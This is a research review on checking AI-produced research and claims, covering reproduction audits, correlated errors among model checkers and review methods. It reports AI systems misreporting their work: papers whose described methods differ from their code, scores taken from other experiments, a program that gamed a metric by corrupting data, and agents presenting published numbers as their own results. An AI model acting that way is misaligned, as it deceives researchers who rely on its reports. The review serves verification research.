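Meng and colleagues (May 2026) gave five AI research systems the same five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between clouds. Each system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote 15 papers. To audit the papers, the researchers reran each submitted program and compared its score with the one in the paper. They left out one problem whose score depends on hardware speed. Models also judged whether the described method matched the code.

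| System | Reported score confirmed | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

DeepScientist's results show why both checks are necessary. Nearly all its scores were reproducible, but two thirds of its papers described a different method from the one that produced their scores. The one score that failed was a cost, where lower is better, but the paper treated higher as better and so presented the worst result as the best.

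Only some of the other failures were misreported results. In four of the seven failures by The AI Scientist v2, the system had taken the score from a different experiment. Two more came from programs that tuned themselves only when a certain setting was on, and that setting was different in the rerun. In one of these, the score fell from 26.26 to 22.34. Several AutoResearchClaw programs crashed because the rerun lacked helper files they needed. These crashes leave the original scores unconfirmed, but they don't show that anyone invented them.

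The researchers built both ScientistOne and the audit, and they adapted the competing systems to tasks those systems weren't designed for. They advise against comparing The AI Scientist v2 with the others on whether methods match code. However, people reviewed every failed score, and the causes of failure are specific enough to be convincing.

ScientistOne ties each number in a draft to a line in its experimental log. Software could match 627 of 639 numbers (98%) to their log lines, and most of the 12 failures were mistakes in extracting the numbers. This protects well against invented or miscopied results, provided the log is correct.

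Dong (November 2026) tested error detection on 74 small packages, each made up of a program, its log, a results file and a report. Every package contained a planted error. In 49 packages, the error made the documents disagree, and software that compared them caught every case. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report, and the software caught none.

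GPT-5.6 Terra read each package four times and flagged 23 of those 25. It usually worked out the correct answer from the code. For example, it calculated a value of 1 where the report had 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 packages without planted errors, but eight of those flags identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. The programs were small enough for the model to work out their results without running them, which would be impossible for an experiment that trains a large model for a week.

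### Repeating published analyses

The best evidence on how AI affects people's checking comes from a randomised experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. Teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and suggest further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

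| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only (33) | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted (35) | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led (35) | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the paper's claims, such as merging two datasets incorrectly. Access to ChatGPT was assigned at random, so using it probably caused the difference. The AI-led teams mostly failed by missing errors, and there was no sign that they reported more false errors.

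The experiment also shows that a result can be reproduced and still be wrong. The organisers had reproduced all the selected results beforehand, although they knew that some of the papers contained coding errors. If the code merges two datasets incorrectly, for example, running it again produces the same wrong number.

The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and agents have since become much better at running other people's code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 results from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced 93.4% of the results, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced 62.1%. Claude Code reproduced every tested result in 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so in 35.8%. Much of the gap came from practical obstacles, such as missing software packages and file paths that existed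 only on the original researchers' computers. Claude Code dealt with all of these, while Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the results.

These rates aren't directly comparable to the 37% in the earlier experiment. Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that came out the same in three manual runs, except for ten that nobody could reproduce from the available material. They also didn't ask the agents to look for errors in the analysis. Their study shows that agents have become good at running published code, but not whether agents now find the major errors that AI-assisted teams missed in 2024.

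Success on famous papers may also depend on the agents recognizing them. On an older benchmark, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. After the researchers removed these details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

Repeating an analysis is even harder without the original code, because papers leave many choices unstated. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) gives as examples the treatment of missing values, sample restrictions and variable transformations. A checker that makes a different choice from the authors can get a different number even if neither has made a mistake.

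### How a new run can mislead

**A new run may not be a fair comparison.** AutoResearchClaw had tested one program with a modified version of the official scoring software, so the official version gave a different score. The people rerunning the work can also make such mistakes. Dong, Zhang and Zheng report that the organisers of a reproduction project at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, withdrew a claim that a published result was wrong. The reproduction had compared running times in different units.

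**The score may not measure what it should.** One task in Meng and colleagues' audit was to arrange the data in a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. A program by AI-Researcher raised its score by moving values into the wrong columns, which ruined the table. Rerunning the program would reproduce that score. Shen and colleagues found that in eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their reported numbers, the code that produced the numbers conflicted with the report's description of the method. Reading the code exposed seven of the eight.

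**The data may be wrong.** Dong planted faults in 140 small tables of scientific data, such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A program written from the tables' documentation caught 92 of the faults with no false alarms. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 65 and flagged four of 140 clean tables. Together they caught 112, because the model caught some faults that the program had no rule for. In one table, it flagged as impossible an average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres. The model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to predict were shuffled. Finding those faults requires comparing many rows, which ordinary software does better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, flagged 67 of the clean tables, often after miscounting the rows or columns.

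An agent that reports a reproduced result may not have run anything. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten results that could not be reproduced because data or code were missing. The agents recognised this every time when they had only the remaining material, but when they also had the published paper, Claude Code recognised it 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%. In the other cases, they tended to give the number printed in the paper as if they had obtained it themselves.

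Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged the agents to choose the analysis closest to the published result. Codex's accuracy on the ten impossible results fell to 60.0%. Claude Code scored 70.0%, slightly better than with the paper and an ordinary prompt, so the paper seems to have been the main problem for that agent. With ten results and three attempts at each, these differences are rough estimates.

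Having the paper did help the agents run difficult code. A sensible compromise is to give an agent the description of the method but withhold the published numbers until it has reported its own. The agent should also supply the exact command, the log and the output files, since its summary of a run isn't evidence that the run took place.

Better materials can also reduce the number of bad reports. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two people reviewed 818 outcomes of agents' attempts to reproduce results from eight papers. They judged 33 of 409 outcomes invalid when the agents used the original code, and 6 of 409 when the agents used a version refined for reproducibility. For research that agents carry out themselves, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes recording each intermediate result, how the agent produced it, how it was scored and why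 the agent selected it. The record would also include any human intervention and the evidence for each claim.

### When the code and data are closed

Sometimes a checker has only documents to compare. In *AutoVerifier*, Du, Dinh and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to examine a 2025 paper in which researchers at the company Kipu Quantum claimed that its algorithm, running on an IBM quantum processor, solved certain optimisation problems faster than conventional methods. Kipu had not released the code or the test problems, and the people using AutoVerifier had no expertise in quantum computing.

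The agent first compared the paper's claims with the paper's own evidence. Of 20 claims, it judged six fully supported, eight partly supported and three overstated. A speed-up of "up to" 80 times was a single best case, while the median was about five to seven times. The advantage of "several orders of magnitude" in the abstract was a forecast with no data behind it.

It also found that the timings were incomplete. The 0.2 to 2.2 seconds reported for the quantum runs left out about 2 seconds for converting the program into a form the processor could execute. Including that step would make the longest run almost twice as long and the shortest eleven times as long. The conventional timings left out about 1.65 seconds of preparation, which mattered less because those runs were typically longer.

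Other documents provided stronger evidence. An independent group had timed the whole process and found no advantage. Researchers at D-Wave, a competitor, had replaced the quantum processor with a simple conventional step and obtained solutions of similar quality. Kipu's own researchers co-wrote a March 2026 paper acknowledging that conventional methods could match or beat the company's approach. AutoVerifier also noted that the original paper's six authors all worked for Kipu, which sells the algorithm, and declared no competing interests. That is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it isn't evidence that the timings are wrong.

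The documents show that the paper claimed more than its data supported and that later tests contradicted its main conclusion. They can't show whether the original timings were accurate or how much the quantum processor contributed to those runs. The most important evidence came from new runs by other researchers, which AutoVerifier found but couldn't repeat. Without those new runs, AutoVerifier could still have pointed out the incomplete timings and exaggerated wording, but it would have had much less reason to reject the claimed advantage.

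AutoVerifier labelled the claimed advantage "Likely Hallucination", a poor description of a disputed measurement. A more accurate one would be that later tests contradict the claim and that outsiders can't check the original timings without the code and test problems.

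## What agreement between checkers shows

When three checkers mark a claim "supported", the claim may have passed only one independent test. Checkers can agree on a false claim if they have all read the same mistaken source, or if similar training leads them to the same mistake. Using a different model doesn't correct an error in the source, and checkers may still all misread a better source in the same way.

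### A shared source

Suppose a manual is wrong on 5% of claims about a program, and several checkers read it perfectly. They always agree, and 5% of their verdicts are wrong. Adding more checkers doesn't change the error rate, because each one only repeats the manual. This would happen with the retry client if everyone read the manual's "three" and nobody opened the code.

Checkers that open different pages can still rely on the same source. A tutorial, a forum answer and a product comparison may all have copied a number from the manual, so three citations can lead back to one statement. Someone has to find out where each page got the number before counting them as separate sources.

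Agreement between two checkers is much stronger evidence when they use different records than when they read the same one. Suppose one checker relies on the manual and another on the code, each gives a wrong verdict on 5% of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. If every verdict is either "true" or "false", the two agree on 90.5% of claims (0.95² + 0.05²), and only about 0.28% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong (0.0025 / 0.905). Records are rarely this independent, though. For example, a programmer who misunderstood a setting may have written both the manual and the comments in the code.

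### Shared tendencies

Models trained on similar text by similar methods can make the same mistakes even when their sources are right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the chance that every member of a panel arrives at the same wrong answer. It needs three quantities, which someone has to measure on questions with known answers:

- a is the checkers' average accuracy.
- ρ is the error correlation, which is 0 if one checker's mistakes reveal nothing about another's and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items.
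- s is the chance that a wrong answer is the one that other mistaken checkers also tend to give.

For M checkers that haven't seen each other's answers, the chance is

sᴹ × ∏ [((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)],

where j runs from 0 to M − 1 and k = 1/ρ − 1. The formula assumes that some items are harder than others, so a mistake by one checker is a sign that the rest may fail too.

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next checker is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. If three checkers are each right 90% of the time and can answer only "true" or "false", any two wrong verdicts on a claim agree, so s = 1. At ρ = 0, every factor is 0.1, and all three checkers are wrong on 0.1% of claims. At ρ = 0.25, k = 3 and the factors are 0.3/3 (10%), 1.3/4 (32.5%) and 2.3/5 (46%), so all three are wrong on 1.5% of claims. At ρ = 0.5, all three are wrong on 3.9% of claims.

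The share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong also depends on how often all three checkers are right. We calculate this by replacing 1 − a with a in the formula. At ρ = 0.25, all three are right on 78.3% of claims and wrong on 1.5%, so the share is 1.5 / (1.5 + 78.3), or 1.9%.

| Error correlation | All three wrong | All three right | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | The same, with a manual wrong on 5% of claims |
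|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 72.9% | 0.14% | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 78.3% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 82.7% | 4.5% | 9.0% |

*Three checkers, each right on 90% of claims. The last column assumes that their misreadings are unrelated to the manual's errors.*

Correlated checkers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In this example, they are unanimous on 73% of claims when ρ = 0 and on 86.5% when ρ = 0.5. A high agreement rate may therefore only reflect similarity between the checkers.

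Adding more checkers of the same kind reduces errors slowly. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, ten checkers are wrong in 1.7% of their unanimous verdicts, over ten times as often as three independent ones. Using more accurate checkers helps more. At the same correlation, three checkers that are each right 99% of the time are wrong in only about 0.3% of their unanimous verdicts.

The calculation treats true and false claims alike, but real checkers may not. If they lean towards approval, a unanimous "supported" deserves less trust than the table suggests. Checkers told to look for faults can also agree on one that isn't there. Liu tested a fuller version of the formula, which allows for several popular wrong answers, on seven sets of exam and competition questions. Its predictions of how often four models would agree on a wrong answer were within about one percentage point on average, but it is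 only a guide for claim checking.

Another common calculation converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models compared pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. This made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.391 and was equivalent to about 2.2. Adding judges with the same average correlation, ρ, can't raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is about five for the first panel and under three for the second. All nine judges in the second panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In just over half of those shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none.

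### How alike the mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both missed a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

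Using models from different developers reduced agreement on wrong answers only a little. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5. The most accurate models therefore tended to make the most similar mistakes. All the models predate mid-2025. Part of their agreement may also come from the questions, since a well-chosen wrong option misleads people too.

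These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose, so they are evidence about s in Liu's formula but not about ρ. They still matter when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. The effect was stronger when the judge and the model it judged came from the same developer.

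Voting doesn't reliably remove shared mistakes. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026, retitled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* for ICML), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues asked five open models, with between 4 and 235 billion parameters, each yes-or-no question 25 times. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including a simple majority and votes weighted by the models' stated confidence, and none improved accuracy consistently. On forecasting questions, every method was about as accurate as a coin toss. On 35 expert-level questions, the individual models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, so the majority was usually wrong too.

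The question sets were small, with 100 questions at most, and some of the results are hard to explain. On common-sense questions, GPT-OSS-120B's single answers were right 65% of the time but its majority answers only 41%. That is possible only if the votes were close on most of the questions where the majority was wrong, yet the paper reports that changing the randomness of the answers changed the majority answer in just 2.9% of cases. Voting also seemed to help some models on factual questions, where GPT-OSS-20B went from 74% to 80%.

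A control experiment in the same study gives better evidence that models share habits as well as knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. A shared preference for one letter can't explain this, because kappa corrects for it, so the models must have been reacting to particular strings in similar ways.

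A single model can also agree with itself and be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 students had collected by asking models each question 50 times. The questions included GPQA, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the GPQA questions, so strong agreement barely indicated whether an answer was right. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when that model reasoned step by step, with 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong, compared with 42% overall.

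Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. A model that answers "C" fifty times may be choosing the third option regardless of its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of these. The models' general preferences for certain answer letters would predict about five such matches. All four models missed the same six questions. Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong on some questions, which would look like a mistake that every model shares. Claude Opus 4.7's score of only 58%, low for so recent a model, adds to this doubt.

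### When different models' agreement helps

Liu (July 2026) reported a much more favourable result. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved a problem once, without seeing the others' work.

| Questions | Share with a unanimous answer | Right when unanimous | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 85.0% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
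| OlympiadBench, olympiad mathematics | 53.4% | 92.5% | 73.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 48.0% | 70.2% | 45.8% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 13.1% | 76.9% | 36.9% |

Agreement raised accuracy on every set, but a unanimous answer in science or general knowledge was still wrong about a quarter of the time or more. The panel's advantage over repeated answers from one model also varied by subject. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the four models solved 70.0% with one attempt each, while one model with 32 attempts solved 43.3%. On GPQA, Liu had both methods choose among the same twelve candidate answers. The panel chose correctly 35.9% of the time and repeated answers 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. When another model wrote the candidates, the gap was 6.6 points.

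The GPQA scores also depend on the grading. The panel was unanimous on 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those answers were marked wrong. Liu read the six and found that two were correct but in an unexpected format. Counting them as correct would raise the panel's accuracy on the unanimous questions from 77% to 85%. In another case, all four models followed the same convention and gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. A reader who wanted the value per mole would have judged them correct.

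The answer format explains much of the difference between these studies. A competition problem may have a thousand possible answers, so several models rarely give the same wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, all four models chose the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time. True-or-false checking is the least favourable format for voting, because all checkers that are wrong about a claim give the same answer. Good results for voting in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that voting works for checking claims.

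What agreement shows also depends on how difficult the question is. Unanimous answers are usually right when most models can answer the question, because the models are accurate. When a question requires knowledge the models lack, they give whatever answer seems most familiar. Similar training makes the same answers seem familiar, so the models can agree on a wrong one.

Using models from different developers helps to the extent that their errors differ. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family, and 0.47 between families. With these values, the formula for three checkers with 90% accuracy and two possible verdicts roughly estimates that about 6.5% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong with one model asked three times, and about 4.1% with models from three families. This is a useful improvement, but still far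 above the 0.14% that independent errors would give.

Models can make similar mistakes even on open-ended questions if they share a bias. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that can't be looked up exactly. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, but would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if the errors had no shared bias.

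In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, discussion made the models agree without making them much more accurate. The models in each team first answered alone, then revised their estimates twice after seeing each other's. By the end, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error its members shared had barely changed. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones may argue better. Still, it is safer to collect each checker's verdict before it sees the others, because agreement reached by discussion can't count as separate findings.

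### Checkers that read the same evidence

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, Ding and Liu, models answered questions without a source to read. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) is closer to claim checking. In November 2026, its experimenters gave every checker the same prepared evidence on 300 public claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. They mixed the evidence for each claim with passages on related topics from other claims' evidence. The verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

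A 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 was right on 186 claims when it read the evidence once. When it read the passages five times, in a different order each time, the majority verdict was right on 196. A procedure called a Tribunal used the same model in several roles. Two roles proposed quotations for and against the claim, software checked that the quotations were genuine, and an auditor judged what each one established without being told which side had proposed it. Software then derived a verdict or abstained.

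The Tribunal gave a verdict on 166 claims. The published counts let us calculate how often the single reading, called the judge, was right when it agreed with the Tribunal and when it didn't. The table also includes this comparison for a larger Qwen model.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, same verdict | 114 | 18 |
| Qwen 9B, different verdict | 7 | 27 |
| Qwen 27B, same verdict | 93 | 15 |
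| Qwen 27B, different verdict | 8 | 37 |

When the judge and the Tribunal agreed, their verdict was correct about 86% of the time with either model. The smaller judge was correct on 73% of the same 166 claims, so agreement was some evidence that a verdict was correct. But both were wrong on 29 of those claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 18 of the 29.

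When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the auditor with Gemma 4, a model from another developer, the Tribunal's accuracy didn't improve and its errors were no more independent of the judge's. In an earlier test, the group used one small model for every role and let it search archived web pages. All 22 of the Tribunal's wrong verdicts in that test were on claims that the judge also got wrong.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, compared ten judges from eight model families on identical evidence. For 215 claims the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted", but judges often ended with "not enough information", partly because software rejected some of their verdicts as inconsistent. No judge ended with that verdict on 76 of these claims, and at least seven did on 26. If each judge had done so at its own rate but independently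 of the others, there would have been about 16 claims on which none did, and probably no claim on which seven or more did.

The cause of this pattern is less clear. Some of the evidence may really have been insufficient, since the researchers hadn't checked whether each set of passages was complete in this part of the study. Judges may also have applied a stricter standard than the people who labelled the claims. In another part of the study, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The labellers treated this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film, but the judge didn't, and many readers would agree with the judge. Ten checkers that share such a standard will agree with one another and be marked wrong on the same claims.

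These two studies tested open models, mostly with about 30 billion parameters or fewer, on general claims such as news and encyclopaedia facts. The strongest models of December 2026 should misread evidence less often and so return fewer wrong unanimous verdicts, even if their remaining errors are just as correlated. It is still unknown how correlated those errors are when such models check technical claims, and the pattern Kim and colleagues found gives no reason to expect a low correlation.

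### Making the same model err differently

Changing the task may help more than changing the model. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with formal specifications, which state in logic what a program should do. One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications by one model, only five were correct, and eight made the same error of allowing a program to return −1 even when such a position existed. A vote would have chosen those eight because they formed the largest group.

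Dai and colleagues instead had the model write each specification in two specially constructed languages. Both could express the correct answer, but their building blocks differed so much that the model couldn't copy the structure of one version into the other. The method accepted a specification only if software could prove that a version in one language was equivalent to a version in the other.

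Two wrong versions in different languages contained the same error less often than two wrong versions in the same language. The rate fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of programming tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on a harder set. Accepted specifications were also correct more often than with voting. With GPT-5.4 mini on the harder tasks, for instance, the share that were correct rose from 28% to 50%.

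The method, however, accepted nothing for most tasks. It covered 30% of the easier set and 9% of the harder one, while voting covered 73% and 49%. Much of voting's extra coverage consisted of incorrect specifications, since the model had produced a correct one for only 39% and 13% of the tasks.

Something similar might work for checking claims. For the retry client, one checker could work out the number of attempts from the code while another writes a test that counts them. A mistake in following the configuration would be unlikely to produce the same wrong number in both. The experiment with specifications makes this plausible, but it didn't test claim checking, and both checkers would still be wrong if they received the wrong version of the program.

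### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between checkers is often more useful than agreement, because it means at least one of them is wrong or understood the claim differently. In the comparison between the judge and the Tribunal, both gave verdicts on 166 claims, and the smaller Qwen judge was wrong on 45 of them. The two disagreed on 27 of those 45 claims, a catch rate of 60%, and on 7 of the 121 that the judge got right, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. They agreed on the other 18 errors, so comparing their verdicts would not have alerted a reader to them.

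Studies of other tasks found the same pattern. In *NoisyCoconut* (2026), error rates were typically 40% to 70% when one model's lines of reasoning led to different answers and generally below 15% when they all led to the same one. Liu compared programs by running them on the same inputs. When four models' programs all behaved alike, the chosen program passed further tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when they didn't.

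Two models can disagree even if only one of them writes an answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first one's answer and measured how improbable each word was according to the second model. If the first model confidently but wrongly states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second may give "1942" a low probability, which marks the answer as suspect. The researchers scored such signals on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 separates right from wrong answers perfectly. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, the second model's measure scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

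The method takes little compute because the second model only reads the answer, and it worked between models of similar size. In several tests on trivia questions, though, the first model's own uncertainty was a better signal. Gorbett and Jana used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The method can also miss errors that both models have learned, because the second model won't assign the wrong answer a low probability.

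Denisov-Blanch and colleagues go further and suggest that, on questions where models are known to fail together, checkers' agreement should be treated as a possible sign of a shared mistake. That makes sense for subjects where someone has already measured such failures. In other subjects it would mean doubting nearly every correct verdict, so it is more practical to open another record or ask a person about the claims the checkers disagree on.

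Sometimes the checkers disagree because the claim is unclear. Dai and colleagues used a programming task to determine whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The description didn't cover the case where the second word is empty. In one of their languages, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" for that case, and in the other all ten required "true". A majority vote within either language would have hidden the ambiguity, but comparing the two languages revealed it. Only the person who set the task could say which answer was intended.

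## Asking a checker to refute, and checking more than once

Someone who wants a second opinion on a claim can tell the checker to refute it, open a new session, switch to another model, or run the same check again. Each method is meant to catch a different kind of error. Published systems often combine several, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

| Choice | What changes | Error it is meant to catch |
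|---|---|---|
| Instruction to refute | The checker looks for reasons why the claim is false | One it misses because it stops at the first supporting passage |
| Fresh context | The checker hasn't seen the earlier reasoning or verdicts | One it accepts because it wrote or approved the claim earlier |
| Different model family | Another developer's model does the check | One that comes from a gap or false belief in the first model's training |
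| Further pass | The same check runs again | One it could have noticed but happened to miss |

In the retry example, a checker told to refute "three retries" may check the code even after finding the number in the manual. A fresh session doesn't contain the conversation in which a model wrote "three". A model from another developer may not have learned the same mistake about how the client works, and a further pass may open the configuration file that the first one skipped. If the checkers can read only the manual, none of these choices will reveal the error.

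### Writing down how a claim could be false

In an *adversarial pass*, the checker is told to refute the claim. This instruction alone may have very little effect. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tested it on an agent that checks each action before carrying it out. The checker had to identify either how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. It also either wrote these points down before testing them or formed them as it went along.

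| Question | Points formed during the check | Points written down first |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true? | Baseline | +3.4 |
| How could this be wrong? | +0.1 | +9.0 |

*Change in the share of tasks completed, in percentage points, calculated from the published differences*

Asking how the action could be wrong helped only when the checker had to commit to specific suspicions, probably because a written suspicion gives the checker something to look up. On the tasks it completed, this agent made 0.76 new lookups per check, compared with 0.33 for a competing agent. For the retry claim, the suspicions might include a different number in the code, a configuration file that overrides that number, and different behaviour for write requests.

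The experiment tested actions rather than citations, and the model's reasoning mode was turned off, so the gain may not carry over to checking citations. The most common remaining error was leaving out a necessary action, which the checker couldn't catch because the agent had never proposed it. A claim checker has the same difficulty with a limitation that a report never mentions, unless someone asks what is missing.

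Stricter instructions also produce more false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on citations in court opinions and legal briefs. A more demanding prompt caught more of the hardest errors, but it raised the false-alarm rate by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points because the models became more likely to flag any citation. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), models given prompts tuned to find errors wrongly flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs. When few claims are false, the added false alarms can outnumber the added catches. If 10 of 100 claims are false, a 20-point rise in the catch rate finds two more errors, while a 10-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds nine wrong flags.

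Even asking for a correction can make a checker stricter. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. Some prompts asked only whether the program met the requirement, while others also asked for an explanation or a corrected program. The models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix the faults they found. The longest prompt asked for the verdict first, so requesting a correction afterward seems to have been enough to change the verdict. Jin and Chen suggest running the original program and the proposed correction through the same tests, which makes the correction useful as evidence.

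To tell whether a prompt makes a checker better or only more suspicious, a tester needs both the catch rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Signal-detection theory, a statistical account of how people and instruments separate signals from noise, combines them in two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the checker separates true from false claims better, while a higher c means that it flags claims less readily. A checker with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 2.12, and so does one with rates of 90% and 20%. The second catches more errors only because it flags claims more readily, with a c of −0.22 instead of 0.22.

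A claim isn't verified just because a checker tried and failed to refute it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, points out that the checker has failed only in the ways it tried. If the model that wrote a proof and the model that checks it share a mistaken assumption, the proof will pass. A false claim can also pass a numerical test that is run with only one set of random numbers. A checker should therefore report what it tried, and "no refutation found" should be an acceptable answer.

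### Checking in a fresh context

Earlier work in a session can change a checker's standards, even when that work concerns something else. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (August 2026) tested three open models on mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct. Before judging each solution, a model saw a finished exchange in which it had checked and repaired a different solution. The control was an exchange of the same length about an unrelated task.

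The earlier check made the models more lenient. False alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. For one model, they fell even further after an exchange in which it had found and fixed a real error.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that c had risen but found no detectable change in d′, though their test was less sensitive to changes in d′ than in c. The drop in false alarms was useful, because most of the false alarms they examined by hand were simply wrong. But a checker that becomes more lenient without becoming more discerning also misses more real errors, so someone who counts only false alarms would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

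*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions on documents closer to technical reports. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. Each of the 30 texts contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them in four ways, with three runs of each.

| Review | Catch rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
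| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh review clearly did better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in that session. Song's first version, published in March 2026, reported a stronger result based on the first of the three runs. The revised version covers all three but excludes one run of the single review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the fresh review would have been significantly better than all the alternatives.

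Language may also have affected the comparison. The fresh sessions answered in English and the original sessions in Korean, and the scoring software compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. The results support using a fresh session for a second review, but they don't show that a review in a fresh session is better than a single review in the original session.

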